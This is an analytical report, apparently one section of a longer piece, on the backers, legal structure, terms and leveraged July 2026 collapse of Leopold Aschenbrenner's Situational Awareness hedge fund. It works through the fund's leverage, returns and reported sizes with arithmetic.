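### Insight or good timing?

Duncan thinks investors recognised real insight. He told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and Shulman were insiders building a fund around their own view of AI, and compared them to the few investors, such as Michael Burry, who foresaw the American mortgage crisis. His main example is the DeepSeek sell-off, when the two bought shares while others sold, having already been following the Chinese company. The hedge fund manager who had asked about venture capital said the pair were more sophisticated about AI than anyone else he spoke to in public markets. Duncan and the manager both had money in the fund, which gave them a reason to praise it, although they had also risked that money on their own judgement.

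People who knew Aschenbrenner from the AI world were less impressed by his ideas. An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken what was already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories and packaged it very well. A former OpenAI researcher said his "superpower" was sensing what people want to hear, and that he had won over powerful people with a story that suited the mood at the time.

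The critics could be right that the essay was unoriginal and Duncan right that it was valuable, because an idea can be common in a few laboratories and still be missing from share prices. An investor can profit from such an idea without having thought of it first. The fund needed the market to have underestimated AI spending, and it probably had. The Decoder noted in August 2026 that the construction boom Aschenbrenner predicted is happening, and blamed the fund's losses on his borrowing. Even after those losses, the fund was up 88.5 per cent for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Luck may also have helped, because the fund's large bet on Intel paid off after the US government and Nvidia both invested in the company, which would have been hard to foresee from an essay about AGI.

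None of this was known in June 2024. The four had only Aschenbrenner's writing, conversation and reputation to go on, and a talent for persuasion counts for a lot in that situation. Investors who joined in 2026 could look at a spectacular, though short, record. The mood explanation therefore fits the first backers better than the later ones. It doesn't fully explain why some technology investors tried to put money in within days of the forced sale. They had just seen how badly the fund could go wrong, although Silicon Valley was still enthusiastic about AI.

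### Did the four names bring in other investors?

Aschenbrenner evidently thought the backers' names would help attract investors, since he put them in the second sentence of his introduction on the essay's website. But no investor in the press coverage cites the four as a reason for investing.

Duncan talked about the essay and Aschenbrenner himself, while the hedge fund manager talked about the case for public markets and the team's knowledge. Aksia counted Aschenbrenner's connections in his favour. This is the closest thing to evidence that the backers' names mattered, but Bao didn't identify those connections in the summary. Aksia's praise didn't bring in many institutions.

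## How is the fund set up, and what happened to the backers' money in 2026?

The four backers helped start the fund, but they have no formal say in what it buys or how much it borrows. Aschenbrenner's management firm makes those decisions. In July 2026, those decisions cost everyone in the fund about two-thirds of their money, though the earliest investors probably still had well more than they put in.

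### Who owns and runs it

Situational Awareness LP employs the staff and picks the investments. A separate Delaware partnership, Situational Awareness Partners LP, is the main fund and holds the investors' money. A Cayman Islands partnership, Situational Awareness Offshore LP, feeds money into the main fund. Managers usually set up such feeders for foreign investors and American tax-exempt organizations, which often prefer not to invest directly through a US entity. The firm has one office, on the fourth floor of 77 Federal Street in San Francisco.

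The Form ADV of March 2026 lists the firm's ownership in ranges. As kiankyars reads it, Aschenbrenner owns between 50 and 75 per cent, Carl Shulman between 25 and 50 per cent, and Nicholas Gross-Whitaker, the chief operating officer, between 5 and 10 per cent. The three shares can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so Aschenbrenner has at most 70 per cent and Shulman at most 45. Aschenbrenner also owns at least 75 per cent of the firm's general partner, which gives him control whatever the exact split.

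The form lists none of the four backers, but it generally covers only owners of 5 per cent or more, so one of them could still own a small share of the firm. They almost certainly have their money in the fund itself, as limited partners. People connected with the firm own about 4 per cent of the fund, so nearly all the money in it belongs to outsiders.

Limited partners can lose what they put in, but no more. In exchange, they normally can't cap the fund's borrowing or dismiss the manager unless the partnership agreement lets them. They can ask questions, offer advice and take their money out when the terms allow. Large early investors often negotiate a side letter that gives them lower fees or more information. It is not public whether any of the four has one.

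### The terms

The fund's terms gave its manager, Aschenbrenner, broad freedom over how to invest. HedgeFundsList's *Situational Awareness Partners LP*, using data from an April 2026 filing, shows that the fund relies on the 3(c)(7) exemption, which is for funds that take money only from very wealthy people and large institutions. The exemption frees them from the borrowing limits that apply to American mutual funds. According to Bao, the offering documents also set no limit on the kinds of securities the fund could hold, on betting for or against them, on concentration or on leverage.

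Investors also got results only once a quarter, while most hedge funds report monthly. Bao writes that some investors, whom the article doesn't name, complained about this and warned Aschenbrenner about his borrowing before the crisis. The Wall Street Journal had reported lock-ups of several years. Their exact length isn't public, and the four backers may have negotiated different lock-ups.

An investor who accepted all this was relying on Aschenbrenner's judgement, with few ways to check it and perhaps no quick way out. But lock-ups are useful when a manager expects a forecast to take years to come true, because investors who leave after one bad quarter can force the fund to sell at a bad time.

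### What San Francisco was for

The essay *Situational Awareness* opens with "You can see the future first in San Francisco," and the fund is based there for that reason. Roytburg (2026) reports in the Fortune article *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that Aschenbrenner shared an office with Dwarkesh Patel and hosted happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The aim was to hear what people building AI expected before investors in New York heard it, and probably also to find private deals. The fund bought into Anthropic in 2025.

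Being on the West Coast did not make anyone at the fund good at managing borrowed money. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes Aschenbrenner as since blaming an "arrogant West Coast attitude" that dismissed East Coast views on AI. Some of the people on the East Coast knew about margin calls. Aschenbrenner said the market had humbled the fund.

### July 2026

By the summer the fund had borrowed heavily to buy shares in AI infrastructure companies, including CoreWeave and the memory maker SK Hynix. It was also betting against software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit, which Aschenbrenner expected AI to hurt, according to The Free Press' *How to lose 35 billion*.

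A fund with $100 of its own money that borrows $200 can hold $300 of shares. If the shares fall by 10 per cent, it has $270 of shares and still owes $200, which leaves $70 of its own money. Its prime brokers, the banks that lend to it and hold its securities as collateral, may then make a margin call, a demand for more collateral. To return to $3 of shares for each $1 of its own money, the fund has to sell $60 of shares while prices are falling.

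In July, investors began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off. Memory-chip shares fell by about 30 per cent, and the semiconductor sector had its worst month since 2002. Roytburg, drawing on the Journal, reports that rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet against those shares, expecting it to have to sell. The fund sold shares to meet the margin calls, which pushed prices down further. In a letter to investors, Aschenbrenner compared the process to a bank run.

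The comparison is a good one, except that the banks were the ones trying to get out. Lock-ups can stop limited partners from withdrawing in a panic, but they don't stop lenders from asking for more collateral, so the four backers could not have saved the fund by being patient.

On 29 July Aschenbrenner tried to raise cash by selling some of the fund's Anthropic shares. Anthropic has to approve transfers of its private shares, so he could approach only firms that already owned some, according to Dina (2026), in *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount*. He offered the shares at a 20% discount to Sequoia, Greenoaks, XN and Michael Dell's family office, and gave them twelve hours to decide. A founder of Greenoaks and the foundation of XN's founder had money in the fund, so a low price would have helped them as buyers but hurt them as investors. The sale fell through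 and the fund kept its stake, despite the article's headline.

Citadel bought most of the public portfolio before the market opened the next morning, for more than 10 per cent below market value, and the fund used the money to repay its lenders. Prices then recovered, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, but the fund had already sold most of the shares that might have made up its losses.

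The Free Press describes Aschenbrenner's approach as "going full Kelly", which it takes to mean chasing the highest return with no regard for risk. But the Kelly formula does take risk into account. It divides the expected yearly return above the cost of borrowing by the variance of returns, which gives the leverage at which money should grow fastest in the long run. Suppose AI shares have a volatility of 50 per cent, so that the variance is 0.25. Fourfold leverage is then right only for someone who expects the shares to beat the cost of borrowing by 100 per cent a year. If they beat it by 50 per cent, the formula gives a leverage of two. At four, long-run growth above the cost of borrowing falls to zero, so an investor who is right about AI can still gain nothing by borrowing too much.

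### What the backers did during the crisis

Roytburg, citing the Journal, reports that Patrick and John Collison spent hours at the fund's offices while Aschenbrenner negotiated with the hedge funds Citadel and Millennium until well past midnight. No other action by any of the four backers during the crisis has been reported.

The report doesn't describe what the brothers did there. They may have advised him on the offers, called people they knew or just kept him company. Delaware law lets limited partners advise a general partner without becoming liable for the fund's debts, so their legal position would not have kept them from helping. But there is no report that they negotiated for the fund or offered it money. Citadel's interest doesn't seem to have depended on them either. According to Butcher in *Morning Coffee*, Citadel has said that it made contact through the fund's treasurer, who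 used to work at Citadel.

Limited partners don't usually sit in a manager's office past midnight. The Collisons were evidently closer to Aschenbrenner than an ordinary investor would be, or had enough money in the fund to want to be there, or both. The coverage doesn't place Friedman or Gross at the offices or describe any part they played, though they could have spoken to Aschenbrenner by phone.

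### How large was the fund, and how much had it borrowed?

Reports put the fund's highest value at either $45 billion or "more than $20 billion". Much of the difference comes from the figures having different dates. Barchart gave the lower figure in June, with returns only to the end of May. The fund was up about 270 per cent for the year by then and 439 per cent by the end of June, so it gained about 46 per cent in June. That would turn $20 billion into about $29 billion.

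Working backwards gives a similar answer. The fund had about $10 billion left after losing 67 per cent in July, which implies about $30 billion at the start of the month. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, a CNBC article (Son, 2026), dates the $45 billion peak to early July. The fund would have had to gain another 50 per cent within weeks to reach that peak from $30 billion. With shares worth three or four times its capital, a rise of 12 to 17 per cent in their prices would have been enough. Alternatively, the $45 billion may include borrowed money. The reports call it "assets" or "capital" without defining either, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

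The same doubt applies to the size of the loss. The widely repeated figure of $35 billion is the $45 billion peak minus the $10 billion that was left. The loss measured from the start of July was closer to $20 billion.

The accounts of the fund's leverage are also imprecise. Roytburg writes that the fund was leveraged three to four times, and explains this as borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. But a fund that borrows three dollars for each of its own has four dollars of shares, which most traders would call fourfold leverage. Son gives "up to 400%" and Stanciuc roughly four to one. Most likely, the shares were worth about four times the capital behind them at the highest point, and somewhat less at other times.

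Even that probably applies only to the public portfolio. If all $30 billion of capital had supported four times as much in shares, a 30 per cent fall would have cost $36 billion and left the fund bankrupt. Instead it kept about $10 billion, mostly in private companies, so it seems to have lost nearly all of the roughly $20 billion of capital behind its public shares. A 30 per cent fall followed by a sale at a 10 per cent discount is a 37 per cent loss, which is enough to wipe out that capital at threefold leverage. This estimate is rough, because the shares didn't all fall equally and the bets against software companies would also have made or lost money.

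The fund's borrowing probably grew during 2026. If the fund had $20 billion at the end of May after a 270 per cent gain, it began the year with roughly $5 billion of its own. Its March filing listed gross assets of $9.28 billion, less than twice that amount, although this figure leaves out much of the exposure a fund can get through derivatives. The filing named Goldman Sachs and Bank of America as prime brokers. HedgeFundsList shows that JPMorgan and Citigroup had joined them by late April.

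### What a dollar became

The fund's reported returns are consistent with one another. A gain of 439 per cent followed by a loss of 65 per cent in the third quarter multiplies an investment by 1.89 (5.39 × 0.35), which matches the 88.5 per cent gain for the year to September that Hedgeweek reports. The loss for the quarter was slightly smaller than July's 67 per cent, so the fund must have gained about 6 per cent over August and September.

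The effect on each investor depended on when they joined. The first row below is an estimate. It starts from a gain of exactly 1,000 per cent between the launch and May 2026, although the reported gain was higher, and assumes that the investor withdrew nothing.

| $1 invested at | Value at end of June 2026 | Value at end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2024 | about $16 | about $5.60 |
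| Start of 2026 | $5.39 | $1.89 |
| Start of June 2026 | about $1.46 | about $0.51 |
| Start of July 2026 | $1.00 | $0.35 |

If each of the four invested at launch and stayed in, the first row applies to them. A backer who put in the $5 million minimum would have had about $80 million at the end of June and $28 million three months later, a painful fall but still an excellent return for less than two years. People who joined in the early summer of 2026 lost half their money or more, even though the fund gained 88.5 per cent for the year.

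The launch estimate can be checked against Varun's figures, which show gains of 67, 33 and 56 per cent in the last three quarters of 2025. Together, those gains multiply money by about 3.5, but the table implies that a launch investor's money had only tripled by the end of that year. Both can be right if the fund lost about 14 per cent in its first five months, which is plausible given the DeepSeek sell-off in January 2025. If the fund broke even in those months, the launch investor would have had about $6.50 at the end of September. Lower fees, if the four negotiated any, would also raise the figure.

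None of these figures includes October, when AI shares fell again. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that at the end of September the fund held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing power. Those shares fell 58 per cent in October and another 11 per cent in the first half of November. If the fund kept the whole stake, it lost about $275 million, or less than 3 per cent of the fund's value. It also held call options, which can quickly lose all their value, on companies including Nebius and Sandisk. The filing doesn't show whether the fund sold any of these holdings before prices fell.

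### The fund in December 2026

The backers' money in the fund now depends more on Anthropic than on any other company. Shortly before Anthropic's public offering, the fund's stake was worth an estimated $5 billion, about half of its remaining assets. After the offering, about 70 per cent of the portfolio was in listed shares and 30 per cent in private companies. Aschenbrenner has told investors that he may reduce the Anthropic holding, although he still likes the shares at the offering price. Three of the backers hold positions at Meta, which competes with Anthropic, so they have an indirect interest in a rival's success.

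Aschenbrenner's letter of 24 November is more than 160 pages long and predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. He expects most of today's companies to lose their value before then, and Nvidia to lose its lead. In early December, The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presented the letter as a summary of how differently Silicon Valley and Wall Street see the future.

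Aschenbrenner promises "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." The fund has stopped borrowing and betting against shares. It has grown from eight employees in June to about 30, including a new chief compliance officer, and is looking for a chief risk officer.

The promise leaves room for more borrowing, and Aschenbrenner wrote that he might borrow again at lower levels. The Financial Times had reported a few days earlier that he was already talking to banks about it and was considering raising new money in 2027, though neither plan is final. Hedgeweek, which summarises that report, adds that JPMorgan withdrew its lending after July. The banks he has approached include Jefferies, which turned the fund down before the crisis because of concerns about its hedging.

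None of the four is reported to have added or withdrawn money since July. Adding money would have been difficult, because the fund still isn't accepting any. If their lock-ups are still running, they may not have been free to withdraw money either.
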